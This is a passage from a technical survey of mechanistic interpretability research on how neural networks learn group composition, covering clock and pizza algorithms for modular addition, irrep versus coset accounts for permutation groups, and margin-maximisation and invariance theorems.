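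$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Bigl|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Bigr|\cos\bigl(w(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

The extra factor shrinks when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, so that their average falls near the centre. With modulus 7 and frequency 1, the pairs (1, 1) and (3, 6) have the same sum, but the factor is 1 for the first and 0.22 for the second, which reduces the margin from 0.38 to 0.08. The pairs with small factors differ between frequencies. For (3, 6), the factors at frequencies 2 and 3 are 0.90 and 0.62, and using all three frequencies together raises the margin to 1.52.

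Zhong and colleagues use two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how the logits respond to small changes in each of the two embeddings. The responses are the same if the network only ever uses the sum of the embeddings. The score was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention. Distance irrelevance is near 0 if the logit of the right answer depends strongly on a − b and near 1 if it does not. It was 0.17 with fixed attention and 0.85 with ordinary attention. When they kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

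In models that blended fixed and ordinary attention in varying proportions, the solutions changed from pizza to clock at a fairly sharp threshold, which moved as the network got wider. So the cyclic group alone did not determine which algorithm the network learned, and the architecture influenced the choice.

Their experiments also produced a result that fits the overall account poorly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the task passed their test for circular embeddings, and no more than 12% of those with two to four layers did. Some embeddings looked like lines or three-dimensional curves. However, the test is strict enough that failing it does not rule out circles. It requires each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave, and principal component analysis mixes frequencies whenever their circles are nearly equal in size.

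### Attempts to unify the two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. They observe that a first-layer neuron's input, before the nonlinear step, is close to a sum of two waves of the same frequency, one in a and one in b, each with its own phase. They prove that if the two phases are equal in every neuron, the inputs to all neurons of that frequency depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of E_a + E_b, which fill a disc. If the phases are independent, the inputs depend on four numbers, the coordinates of E_a and E_b separately, and the pairs (E_a, E_b) form a torus, which projects onto the flat disc.

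Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four architectures. Networks with fixed attention, ordinary attention, or summed embeddings and no attention almost always learned nearly equal phases and therefore discs. Networks with concatenated embeddings learned tori. Even the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published showed a disc, with two principal components accounting for over 99% of the variance. They conclude that the clock does not occur naturally.

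That conclusion holds for the version of the clock in which attention adds the angles before the neurons receive them. After the neurons' nonlinear step, Nanda and colleagues did find cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), which explained over 90% of the variance along each of the ten output directions. The two results are compatible if the neurons do most of the multiplication. Whatever the algorithms are called, Zhong and colleagues found that the networks differ in how much their logits depend on a − b.

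McCracken and colleagues give a less detailed account that covers more networks, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a number modulo 91 is determined by its remainders modulo 7 and 13. For example, only the number 10 has remainders 3 and 10. The numbers that share a given remainder form a coset, so finding the number means intersecting two cosets. With modulus 66, a neuron of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers and so treats all members of a coset alike. With modulus 67, which is prime, the same frequency has no exact cosets, and the neuron is active on what McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset, a set of numbers that are consecutive when counted in steps of a suitable size. On this view, every network picks a few frequencies and intersects the approximate cosets that contain the answer, and clock and pizza are two ways of doing so.

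In support, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in networks of up to four layers, mostly without losing accuracy. They also found that networks trained modulo 66 favour frequencies with exact cosets. For a prime modulus, though, an approximate coset is just the set of numbers where a cosine is high, so the idea of approximate cosets adds little there to the claim that each neuron has a single frequency.

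*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) varies the training method instead of the architecture. Its networks took two numbers side by side as input and added them modulo 31. Every method that led to grokking produced periodic solutions with distance irrelevance above 0.97, so none of them used the pizza algorithm. The number of neurons involved depended on the method. The standard method used about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first layer, and giving each neuron a training signal of equal size raised this to 254.

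They also point out that a good fit to the clock formula is not enough to identify the algorithm, since the formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial pizza logits. In their standard network, waves in a + b − c explained only 57% of the variance in the logits. The fitted waves alone still classified every unseen pair correctly, but the Fourier description leaves out much of what the network computes.

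### How noisy neurons produce a clean answer

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) work out in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* how neurons that each have a single frequency together produce cos(w(a + b − c)), which none of them computes alone. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on all 529 pairs modulo 23. After training, each neuron's input weights followed cos(wa + φ), with the same weights for a and b, and its output weights followed cos(wc + ψ) at the same frequency. Every neuron's output phase was twice its input phase, ψ = 2φ. The neurons covered all 11 frequencies with similar strength, and within each frequency the phases were spread evenly around the circle.

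The network used ReLU neurons, which set negative values to zero, but a squaring function is easier to analyse. To check that the difference doesn't matter, He et al. replaced the ReLU after training. Accuracy stayed at 100% with squares or absolute values, but fell to about 4%, chance level, with cubes or no nonlinearity. Only the even part of the function matters, because the odd part cancels across neurons with evenly spread phases.

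With squares, a neuron contributes to the logit of c an amount proportional to

$$\cos^2\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\bigl[\cos(w(a+b-c))+2\cos(wc+2\varphi)+\cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\bigr].$$

The first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two are noise, but they depend on φ and average out over neurons with evenly spread phases. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote. The factor in front remains, and it is the square of the pizza's factor. Summing over all frequencies gives, up to a constant,

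$$-1+\tfrac p2\,[c=a+b]+\tfrac p4\,[c=2a]+\tfrac p4\,[c=2b],$$

where each bracket is 1 if the equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the right answer, 2, gets 2.5. The numbers 6 and 5, which are twice 3 and twice 6, get 0.75, and all others get −1. The vote thus leaves two false peaks, but the right answer always beats them.

He and colleagues prove this formula for squared neurons with exact phase alignment and perfectly balanced frequencies and phases. The trained network meets these conditions approximately. They also prove how the alignment arises, again for squared neurons, with all pairs in the training set and very small initial weights. A neuron starts as a random mixture of frequencies, each with an input size α, an output size β and a misalignment D = 2φ − ψ. Early in training these follow

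$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$

while D shrinks towards zero. Each frequency grows independently of the others, and faster once it is large and well aligned, so a small early lead becomes overwhelming. If all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest misalignment wins. Which frequency a neuron ends up with is therefore an accident of its initial weights.

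*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis presupposes the Fourier basis and so does not explain why training would find it. The form of the task partly explains this. While the weights are small, the loss depends on a neuron mainly through the sum of θ(a)θ(b)ξ(a + b) over all pairs (a, b), where θ and ξ are the neuron's input and output weights. By the convolution theorem, this sum splits into separate terms, one for each frequency. The split is exact only if the sum includes every pair, but when grokking occurs, the network is trained on only some of them.

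For that case He and colleagues rely on experiments. When they held out a quarter of the pairs and added weight decay, the neurons first memorised the training set with a mixture of frequencies. Weight decay then removed the losing frequencies, and the test loss fell. Some of the test pairs require no further learning, because a network that treats its two inputs alike and has learned 3 + 6 will also get 6 + 3 right.

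### What the cyclic case cannot show

The complex irreps of a cyclic group are single numbers, and multiplying them only adds their angles. Modular addition therefore cannot show whether a network has learned to multiply matrices or only to add angles. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend their proof to arbitrary finite groups in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Group Representations*. They note that a 3×3 matrix has no single phase, so the rule ψ = 2φ has no direct counterpart for such matrices.

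The order of the inputs doesn't matter in a cyclic group. The pizza algorithm relies on this because it averages the two input embeddings, and the average is the same in either order.

A prime modulus further limits what these experiments can show. Multiplying every number by a fixed nonzero factor preserves the addition table and can turn any nonzero frequency into any other. No nonzero frequency is therefore inherently easier than the rest, so the frequencies a network learns are no evidence of which kinds of irreps training favours. A group of prime order also has no subgroups apart from the identity and the whole group, so no competing explanation can be based on exact cosets. The group of permutations of five objects, by contrast, has irreps of dimensions 1, 4, 5 and 6, and many subgroups.

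## What do networks learn when the group is not commutative?

Adding angles cannot reproduce a non-commutative group, such as the symmetries of an equilateral triangle, because the sum is the same in either order. Matrix products can depend on order, and Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use them.

### Composing two moves of the triangle

In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its neurons to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate c by the character of abc⁻¹. The final matrix holds ρ(c⁻¹) for every c, so the last step only multiplies the entries of ρ(ab) by fixed numbers and adds the results.

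Take the triangle group S₃ with a = r and b = s. In the two-dimensional irrep,

$$
\rho(r)\rho(s)=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}=\rho(rs).
$$

Multiplying in the other order gives ρ(r²s), which is also correct, since sr = r²s. The six candidates then get these characters:

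| Candidate c | abc⁻¹ | Trivial | Sign | Two-dimensional | Sum weighted by dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rs | e | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| s | r | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| r²s | r² | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| e | rs | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| r | r²s | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| r² | s | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column counts the two-dimensional character twice, so the right answer gets 1 + 1 + 2 × 2 = 6. In every finite group, this weighted sum equals the size of the group for the right answer and zero for all others. A network can find the right answer without the whole sum. The two-dimensional irrep alone scores rs 2 higher than the next-best answer, whereas the sign irrep alone leaves the three reflections tied.

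### Features that are matrices

Interpretability researchers often treat a feature as a direction, where projecting the activations onto one vector gives the feature's value as a single number. A frequency on the clock needs two directions, a cosine and a sine. For an irrep of dimension d, the feature is a d×d matrix, whose entries require up to d² directions.

The standard irrep of S₅, for example, gives a 4×4 matrix for each of the 120 permutations. It comes from shuffling five numbers that add up to zero, just as the triangle's two-dimensional irrep comes from shuffling three. Each of the sixteen matrix entries is a function on the group, and together they span a sixteen-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional space of all such functions. Changing the basis of the irrep mixes the entries but leaves the subspace unchanged, so no single entry is a feature in its own right.

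A network also has to combine matrix entries, because each entry of ρ(ab) depends on a whole row of ρ(a) and a whole column of ρ(b). *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), one of several works with theorems that predict the learned features, therefore describes these features as matrices of coupled coefficients.

A clock rotation is a 2×2 matrix, but its four entries contain only two different functions up to sign, so the hours fit on a circle in a plane. In the two-dimensional irrep of S₃, the four entries are linearly independent, so the six moves occupy four dimensions. Plotting ρ(g)u for a fixed vector u gives a triangle or a hexagon, which shows only two of those dimensions.

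### Evidence from permutations of five objects

Chughtai and colleagues' main network has separate embeddings for a and b, one layer of 128 neurons and a final matrix. They trained it on S₅, which has 14,400 pairs of elements. Apart from the trivial, sign and standard irreps, S₅ has a second four-dimensional irrep (the standard one multiplied by the sign), two five-dimensional ones and a six-dimensional one. After grokking, the network used only the sign and standard irreps.

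The logits have a correlation of 0.51 with the sign character, 0.77 with the standard character and zero with the others. The two characters together explain 85% of the variance. Replacing the logits with the best-fitting combination of the two reduced the loss by 70%, so the unexplained part had been slightly harmful.

The embeddings had 17 independent dimensions out of a possible 120, with 16 for the standard irrep and one for the sign irrep. Of the 128 neurons, 119 handled the standard irrep, seven handled the sign irrep, and two never fired.

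In the standard neurons, the entries of ρ(ab) account for only 11% of the variance, while those of ρ(a) and ρ(b) account for 77%. Yet removing the ρ(ab) directions raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, well above the 4.79 of uniform guessing, and removing the others left it unchanged. Chughtai and colleagues also reconstructed the 4×4 matrices ρ(ab) almost exactly from the activations.

The sign irrep is useful even though it does not distinguish most permutations. The standard character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one. The right answer gets 4, and the closest wrong answers, which differ from it by a swap of two objects, get 2. The sign character is 1 for the right answer and −1 for those wrong answers. Adding it with equal weight widens the margin over the best wrong answer from 2 to 3.

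Chughtai and colleagues used this task to test the universality hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits when trained on similar tasks. They trained this architecture and one-layer transformers, with four random starts each, on each of seven groups: C₁₁₃, C₁₁₈, D₅₉, D₆₁, S₅, S₆ and A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects. On average, the irreps a network used explained at least 93% of the variance in its embeddings and final matrix. Removing their contribution to the logits raised the average loss above 5.9 for every group. Keeping only that contribution usually did little harm, although for transformers on C₁₁₈ the loss rose from almost zero to 0.25.

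The choice of irreps was much less regular. Over 50 random starts on S₅, the sign and standard irreps appeared most often and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Some networks learned two irreps and others more, and transformers learned fewer than the simpler networks despite having more parameters. The researchers call this weak universality, meaning that the networks all use circuits from one family, but the particular circuits depend on the random start.

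They had expected networks to learn mostly low-dimensional irreps, but this was largely wrong. Networks learned five-dimensional irreps in some runs. They also learned the standard irrep more often than its product with the sign, which has the same dimension and a wider margin (3 instead of 2).

### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They trained 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆ and examined each neuron's input before the nonlinear step, which is the sum of a number that depends on a and a number that depends on b. In most neurons, each of these numbers took only a few values and was nearly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. S₅ has 156 subgroups and S₆ has 1,455, so they could compare every neuron with every subgroup. By their measure, over 99% of the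 neurons were at least partly concentrated on cosets, and most were almost perfectly concentrated.

Suppose a neuron tests whether the product ab sends object 1 to place 5. The permutation b moves object 1 to some place k, and a then moves whatever is in place m to place 5, so ab sends object 1 to place 5 exactly when k = m. In an example from Stander and colleagues, the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron adds the value of place m and subtracts the value of place k, so the result is zero when k = m. Otherwise it is positive or negative, and the ReLU keeps only the positive results. Another neuron with both signs reversed responds when the first neuron's result is negative.

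The permutations that send object 1 to place 5, for example, form a coset, and a neuron for that coset is active only when the product lies outside it. The final matrix then favours the permutations outside that coset. There are 25 such cosets, one for each pairing of an object with a place. Every permutation lies in exactly five of them, and those five identify it. Every wrong answer therefore lies in at least one coset that does not contain the product, and it loses support there. None of these steps multiplies matrices. Every network also had at least two neurons that tracked whether the product was an even or odd permutation.

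Stander and colleagues tested this circuit by altering the trained S₅ networks:

| Change | Mean accuracy | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 0.00000197 |
| Swap the embeddings of a and b | 1% | 4.76 |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | about 22.4 |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 0.00000197 |
| Replace the ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 0.0000000000004 |

The results fit the circuit. Two values that cancel still cancel if both change sign, but not if only one does. A single neuron can detect every mismatch with the absolute value, but not with the ReLU.

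Stander and colleagues argue that correlations with characters cannot distinguish between the two accounts. For the standard irrep, the character of abc⁻¹ is the number of objects that ab and c send to the same place, minus one. The number of such objects is also the number of the 25 cosets that contain both ab and c. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces logits that match the character up to that constant, without computing a trace. They prove a more general version for conjugate subgroups, meaning subgroups that are the same up to relabelling by a group element.

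The reconstructed matrices are ambiguous for the same reason. The product ab can be written as a 5×5 permutation matrix whose entry in row i and column j is 1 if ab sends object j to place i, so its 25 entries are the 25 coset memberships. Removing the constant part leaves the standard irrep. Recovering ρ(ab) from the activations shows that the network encodes the product in this form, but not that it computed the product by multiplying ρ(a) by ρ(b).

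Stander and colleagues cite the concentration itself, which the matrix algorithm does not predict, as positive evidence for cosets. They also found that the output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 0.81, while those of neurons for different but conjugate subgroups had a correlation near zero, even though such neurons often belong to the same irrep. Except for the sign irrep, they found no lookup table of irrep matrices and no evidence that the neurons multiply them.

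### Finite sets that an irrep permutes

The tests in the table are weak evidence for cosets. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated them on addition modulo 53, a group of prime order that has no subgroups from which to build a coset circuit. Every change had the same kind of effect as in S₅. For example, swapping the embeddings reduced accuracy to 4%, and replacing the ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss from 0.071 to 0.0045. The last result has a cause already seen in addition modulo 23. The odd part of the ReLU cancels across neurons, which leaves half the absolute value.

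Wu and colleagues then examined which combinations of an irrep's entries the neurons use, and found finite sets of vectors, called ρ-sets, that the irrep's matrices permute. The corners of the triangle are such a set for S₃. The weights contained a tetrahedron in networks trained on S₄ and an icosahedron in networks trained on A₅. The standard irrep of S₅ gives five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. These sets are orbits with non-trivial stabilizers, like the polyhedra that came from the rotations of the cube.

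Call the vectors v₁, v₂ and so on. There is at least one neuron for every pair (i, j), and all of them share a direction u:

$$
\text{activation}=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(v_i^{\top}\rho(a)u-u^{\top}\rho(b)v_j\bigr),\qquad \text{output weight for }c=-v_i^{\top}\rho(c)v_j .
$$

The matrices only permute the vectors, so each term in the activation is the height of one vector along u. The values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 in the coset example are five such heights. For the standard irrep, the output weight is lowest for exactly the candidates c that send j to i, so the weight encodes a coset.

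The calculation for rs now takes nine neurons. If u is chosen so that the triangle's corners A, B and C have heights 1, 0 and −1, only three of the neurons fire when a = r and b = s. The neuron for "B stays at B" has activation 2, and those for "B goes to C" and "C goes to B" each have activation 1. Adding up the activations that count against each candidate gives 0 for rs, 1 for r and r², and 2 for e, s and r²s. The correct answer ranks first, as it does with the character, but the wrong answers rank in a different order. So the network uses the irrep to find ab, but it doesn't compute exactly the trace that Chughtai and colleagues described.

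Wu and colleagues prove a result that connects the earlier findings. If an input weight, as a function on the group, uses only one irrep and is constant on the cosets of a subgroup, it must have the form v_iᵀρ(g)u (or its mirror image), with v_i in a ρ-set. The converse also holds, and the subgroup is the stabilizer of v_i. Neither property alone guarantees this form. A function that is constant on cosets can mix several irreps, while the standard character uses one irrep but is not constant on any cosets.

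The ρ-sets also offer a reason why dimension did not predict which irreps networks learn. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, except that two neurons suffice for the sign irrep. Irreps with small sets are therefore cheaper:

| Irrep of S₅ | Dimension | Directions | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons for a complete circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Standard | 4 | 16 | 5 | 25 |
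| First five-dimensional | 5 | 25 | 6 | 36 |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 16 | 10 | 100 |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 25 | 12 | 144 |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 36 | 20 | 400 |

Wu and colleagues report that this order matches how often the irreps appeared in the 50 runs on S₅, although Chughtai and colleagues describe the middle three as about equally common. The second five-dimensional irrep is hard for the theory to explain because it appeared in some runs, even though a network with 128 neurons is too small for its complete circuit.

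### What the accuracy bounds cover

To measure how much of a network their account explains, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that proves lower bounds on the network's accuracy. The program first builds an idealised network whose ρ-sets are exact. Its logits depend only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so the right answer has the same margin for every input pair, and the program needs to check only one pair to find it. The program then calculates how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. If the margin exceeds that difference for a pair, the real network must get the pair right.

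For 100 networks trained on S₅, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for testing every pair. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them. It gave no guarantee for roughly half, although those networks were just as accurate. In many of these, either the direction u varied between neurons or some pairs (i, j) had no neuron. The 55 networks with neither fault had an average guaranteed accuracy of 91.7%. The account held less often for other groups, as 48% of the networks for S₄ and 78% of those for A₅ had one of the faults.

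A similar program based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% accuracy in every experiment. This is weaker evidence against cosets than it seems, because turning an informal explanation into a bound requires choices, and Wu and colleagues say that some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. Their bounds also cover only accuracy, since attempts to bound the loss gave nothing useful. The running time excludes the search for the ρ-sets, and testing all 14,400 pairs is easy anyway. In practice, the bounds are useful as a measure of understanding. Every network Wu and colleagues examined showed both irreps and cosets, and it was clear only from the failed bounds that about half of the networks worked in some way the theory did not describe.

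### Two groups with the same character table

In June 2026, a researcher tried to separate the irrep and coset accounts using two groups of order 104. One is the dihedral group of a regular 52-sided polygon, which has 52 rotations and 52 reflections. The other is the dicyclic group, which also has 52 rotations, but applying any of its other 52 elements twice gives a half turn, whereas applying a reflection twice gives the identity. The two groups have the same character table, so a measurement that depends only on characters cannot distinguish them.

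The matrices that give these characters do differ between the two groups. In a real plane, an element that reverses the direction of every rotation must act as a reflection, so applying it twice gives the identity. In 13 of the dicyclic group's 25 two-dimensional irreps, including all the faithful ones, applying such an element twice must give a half turn instead, which is impossible with real 2×2 matrices. These irreps are called quaternionic, and writing them with real numbers takes 4×4 matrices. The subgroups differ too. Every reflection in the dihedral group forms a two-element subgroup with the identity, whereas the dicyclic group has only one subgroup of that size.

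The researcher trained one-layer transformers from 38 random starts for each group. For the dihedral group, 35 runs grokked, after an average of about 20,000 passes through the training pairs. For the dicyclic group, 29 grokked, after about 40,000. The difference in counts is weak evidence, since by Fisher's exact test a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in nine. The difference in speed is more convincing, and it also appeared in networks without attention, where all six runs for each group grokked, after about 5,600 passes for the dihedral group and 16,100 for the dicyclic. Among the transformers that failed to grok, six of the nine dicyclic runs stayed below 50% accuracy on unseen pairs, while the three dihedral runs ended between 94% and 99%.

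The coset test used 27 starts for which networks had grokked on both groups. A linear classifier predicted the coset of the product from the activations. The test compared its accuracy with the accuracy achievable from the irreps the networks already used. The classifier's accuracy was slightly lower on average, by 0.055 for the dihedral group and 0.044 for the dicyclic group, so the cosets were no easier to decode than the irreps would explain.

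However, this test covered only normal subgroups. Their cosets form a quotient group, whose irreps are also irreps of the full group, so under both accounts a network should contain this information. The coset circuit of Stander and colleagues relies mainly on subgroups that are not normal, such as the pairs {e, reflection} in the dihedral group. The result also agrees with the account of Wu and colleagues, in which cosets and irreps are two properties of the same weights.

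The search for a matrix-level difference measured how much better the full matrices of abc⁻¹ predict the logits than their traces do. The improvement averaged 0.074 of the variance for the dihedral group and 0.055 for the dicyclic group, a difference well within the variation between runs (p = 0.25). This measure combines all the irreps and neurons in a network, so it could miss a difference at the level of individual neurons. Wu and colleagues found such a difference in preliminary work, where the matrix describing a neuron's weights had rank one for real irreps and rank four for quaternionic ones.

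A single pair of groups with the same character table is enough to show that the table does not determine how hard a group is to learn. The two groups differ in both their type of irrep and their subgroups, so the comparison cannot isolate which difference is responsible. The size of the ρ-sets may explain the result. In a quaternionic irrep of the dicyclic group, an element that fixes any nonzero vector fixes every vector, so the smallest ρ-set is twice as large as in the corresponding dihedral irrep. This would make a complete circuit four times as large. The experiment did not test this explanation, and other pairs of groups with the same character table might behave differently. An attempt to prepare a pair with five-dimensional irreps failed at the first step, because a network trained on a group of order 125 reached only about 11% accuracy on unseen pairs of elements after a million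 passes.

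## Do invariance and margin maximization force irreducible features?

A lookup table can solve any group composition task, so the task alone doesn't explain why trained networks contain irreps. Several theorems give conditions under which a network must contain irreps, or must at least carry the group's action through its layers. These theorems assume the network is already invariant, equivariant or optimal in some sense. Other theorems address whether gradient descent reaches such a network.

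### From invariance to irreps

A single neuron takes as input the earlier pattern x of twelve numbers around a dial. It multiplies the numbers by complex weights w₀ to w₁₁, adds the results and outputs the squared absolute value of the sum. We assume that this output never changes when the pattern rotates.

Rotating the pattern by an hour has the same effect as shifting the weights by an hour the other way, so the shifted weights give the same function as the original ones. That function determines the weights up to a complex factor of length one, because the patterns with output zero are those orthogonal to w, which fixes the direction of w, and the size of the other outputs fixes its length. The shifted weights therefore equal the original weights times some factor u. Twelve shifts restore the original weights, so u¹² = 1. Each weight is then its neighbour times the same twelfth root of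 one, so the twelve weights form a wave of a single frequency.

Marchetti and colleagues generalise this argument to every finite group in *Harmonics of Learning*. A unit of their model holds a d×d matrix W(g) for each group element g. The model has "unitary symmetries" if two sets of weights of equal size can give the same function only when they differ by a unitary matrix in each unit. Invariance then supplies a unitary matrix ρ(g) for every g. Since two shifts in a row make another shift, these matrices form a representation, and

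$$W(g)=W'\rho(g)^{\dagger}$$

for some fixed matrix W′.

Invariance alone gives a representation, which is irreducible because of a further assumption, surjectivity, that the matrices W(g) span the space of d×d matrices. In the triangle group, this means that four of a unit's six 2×2 matrices must be linearly independent. The two-dimensional irrep meets this requirement, but a unit with the trivial and sign irreps side by side on the diagonal has only two linearly independent matrices, so the assumption excludes it. For a commutative group with d = 1, surjectivity only requires a nonzero weight.

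Complex weights also matter. If a neuron with real weights outputs the square of its weighted sum, invariance on the dial requires every shift to either preserve the weights or flip all their signs. Only the constant pattern and the alternating one (k = 6) satisfy this. A real network can still use the other frequencies by adding the squares of a cosine neuron and a sine neuron, but then the neurons are invariant only as a pair. Marchetti and colleagues leave the real version of their theorem to future work.

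For deep networks, their result covers only commutative groups and only the first layer. It assumes that the neurons' weight vectors are orthogonal and that, near zero, the later layers add up the neurons' outputs with distinct, nonzero coefficients. A simple network shows why the coefficients must differ. Each of its twelve neurons takes one hour of the dial as input, and the network adds up their outputs with equal coefficients. Rotating the pattern permutes the outputs, so the sum is invariant, yet no neuron's weights form a wave. The same happens in an image network that applies one filter at every position and averages the results.

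### Reading the group from the weights

If the weights of all units together are orthonormal, up to a common scale, every irrep appears in exactly one unit. The first layer is then the complete group Fourier transform, up to a fixed matrix in each unit. Setting W(e) to the identity matrix removes this ambiguity. One can then compose two group elements by multiplying their matrices in every unit and finding the element whose matrices are closest to the products. In the exact case, the distance is zero for the correct element and √(2|G|) for every other, where |G| is the size of the group.

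This gap leaves room for error, and Marchetti and colleagues prove that the procedure still works for nearly invariant networks. With exactly orthogonal weights, the proof needs every shifted copy of a unit's weights to lie within

$$\frac{\sqrt{1/2}}{\sqrt{|G|}+1}$$

of a unitary multiple of the original. For a cyclic group of six elements this is 0.205, or about 8% of the length of a neuron's weight vector. For one of 120 elements it is only 0.5%.

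They tested the procedure on C₆, on C₂ × C₂ × C₂ and on the triangle group. The network received pairs of random patterns related by an unknown group element, and the training loss penalised different outputs for the two patterns and departures from orthogonality. The network recovered all three multiplication tables. With noise added to the patterns, it still succeeded in most of 20 runs up to a noise level of about half a standard deviation, but failed abruptly above that. However, the researchers had given the units the dimensions of the group's irreps in advance, and the orthogonality penalty promotes a complete set of irreps. The experiment therefore confirms the theorem for a model designed to satisfy it, but doesn't show that ordinary networks satisfy it too.

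The theory also assumes that every transformation in the group except the identity moves every input position. Image rotations violate this assumption because they leave the central pixel in place. The theory does not explain filters that respond to a wave in one small patch of an image, which are common in vision networks, because such localised waves are not representations.

### The largest margin

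Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, replace invariance with a preference for confident answers from small weights. Their network has one hidden layer of squaring neurons, and its logit for candidate c is

$$f(a,b)[c]=\sum_i \bigl(u_i(a)+v_i(b)\bigr)^2\,w_i(c).$$

The margin for an input pair is the correct answer's logit minus the highest wrong logit, and the network's margin is the smallest over all pairs. Doubling all the weights multiplies every logit by eight, so margins should be compared only between networks of the same total size. Morwani and colleagues measure size by cubing the length of each neuron's vector of input and output weights and adding up the results. Scaling a neuron's weights then changes its contribution to this sum and its effect on the logits by the same factor, and splitting the neuron into several smaller copies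 changes neither.

Training usually minimises prediction error plus a penalty on the weights. Wei and colleagues proved that as the penalty shrinks to zero, the margin of the optimal weights for this objective approaches the largest possible margin.

To prove that a network θ* has the largest margin, Morwani and colleagues pair it with a probability distribution q* over the input pairs. Each must be optimal against the other. The distribution puts weight only on pairs where the margin of θ* is smallest, and no network of the same size has a larger average margin under q* than θ*. For any competitor θ it follows that

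$$\text{margin of }\theta\ \le\ \text{average of }\theta\text{ under }q^*\ \le\ \text{average of }\theta^*\text{ under }q^*\ =\ \text{margin of }\theta^*.$$

For modular addition, q* gives all p² pairs the same weight. The margin depends on the highest wrong logit, and which wrong answer has it depends on the whole network. To avoid this dependence, the proof subtracts the average wrong logit from the right one instead. This averaged margin is never smaller than the true margin, and the two are equal when all wrong answers have the same logit. The averaged margin is a sum of contributions from the neurons, so one can optimise each neuron separately.

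### Why one neuron holds one frequency

Expanding the square in one neuron gives terms in u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The first two vanish on average, because each involves only one of the inputs and averaging over the other reduces w to its mean, which one can set to zero. The product term remains. Written in frequencies, the neuron's average margin is

$$\frac{4}{(p-1)p^2}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}|\hat u_k||\hat v_k||\hat w_k|\cos(\theta_{u,k}+\theta_{v,k}-\theta_{w,k}),$$

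where hats mark the strengths of the frequencies and θ their phases.

The limit on size doesn't restrict the phases, so the best neuron makes every cosine equal to 1, which means that its output phase is the sum of its two input phases. The rule ψ = 2φ from He and colleagues is the special case in which the input phases are equal. Let E_k, the energy at frequency k, be the sum of the squares of the three strengths at that frequency. The product of the strengths is at most (E_k/3)^{3/2}, and the limit on size fixes the total of the E_k. Since the exponent is greater than 1, the margin is largest when all the energy is in one frequency. A neuron that divides its energy equally between two frequencies gets 2 × (1/2)^{3/2}, or about 71%, of the margin of a neuron that uses only one.

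To complete the proof, Morwani and colleagues build a network from such neurons. By the angle formulas, cos(w(a + b − c)) is a sum of four products, each with one factor for a, one for b and one for c. Two squaring neurons produce each product, because (x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy. With eight neurons for each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies, the network has 4(p − 1) neurons, the width the theorem requires. It gives all wrong answers the same score, as the sum of the three frequencies modulo 7 did. *Why Do You Grok?* (2024) contains a similar construction with at most 4p neurons.

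The tie also explains why the optimum needs every frequency. With uniform weight on all pairs, every maximum-margin network must give the right answer a higher logit and all the wrong answers the same lower one. This pattern contains every nonzero frequency equally, and each neuron can supply only one.

The argument shows that waves are the efficient way to do addition under this measure of size, but they are only one of many correct solutions. Morwani and colleagues also describe a network that fits the whole addition table using two neurons for each input pair, with weights that contain all frequencies equally. For a modulus of 71, a direct calculation gives this lookup table about a sixth of the largest margin.

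In their experiment with that modulus, a squaring network trained with the matching penalty approached the predicted margin, and almost every neuron had a single frequency. A ReLU network with the ordinary penalty on squared weights came close, with about 90% of a typical neuron's energy in its main frequency. Both networks used all 35 frequencies about equally.

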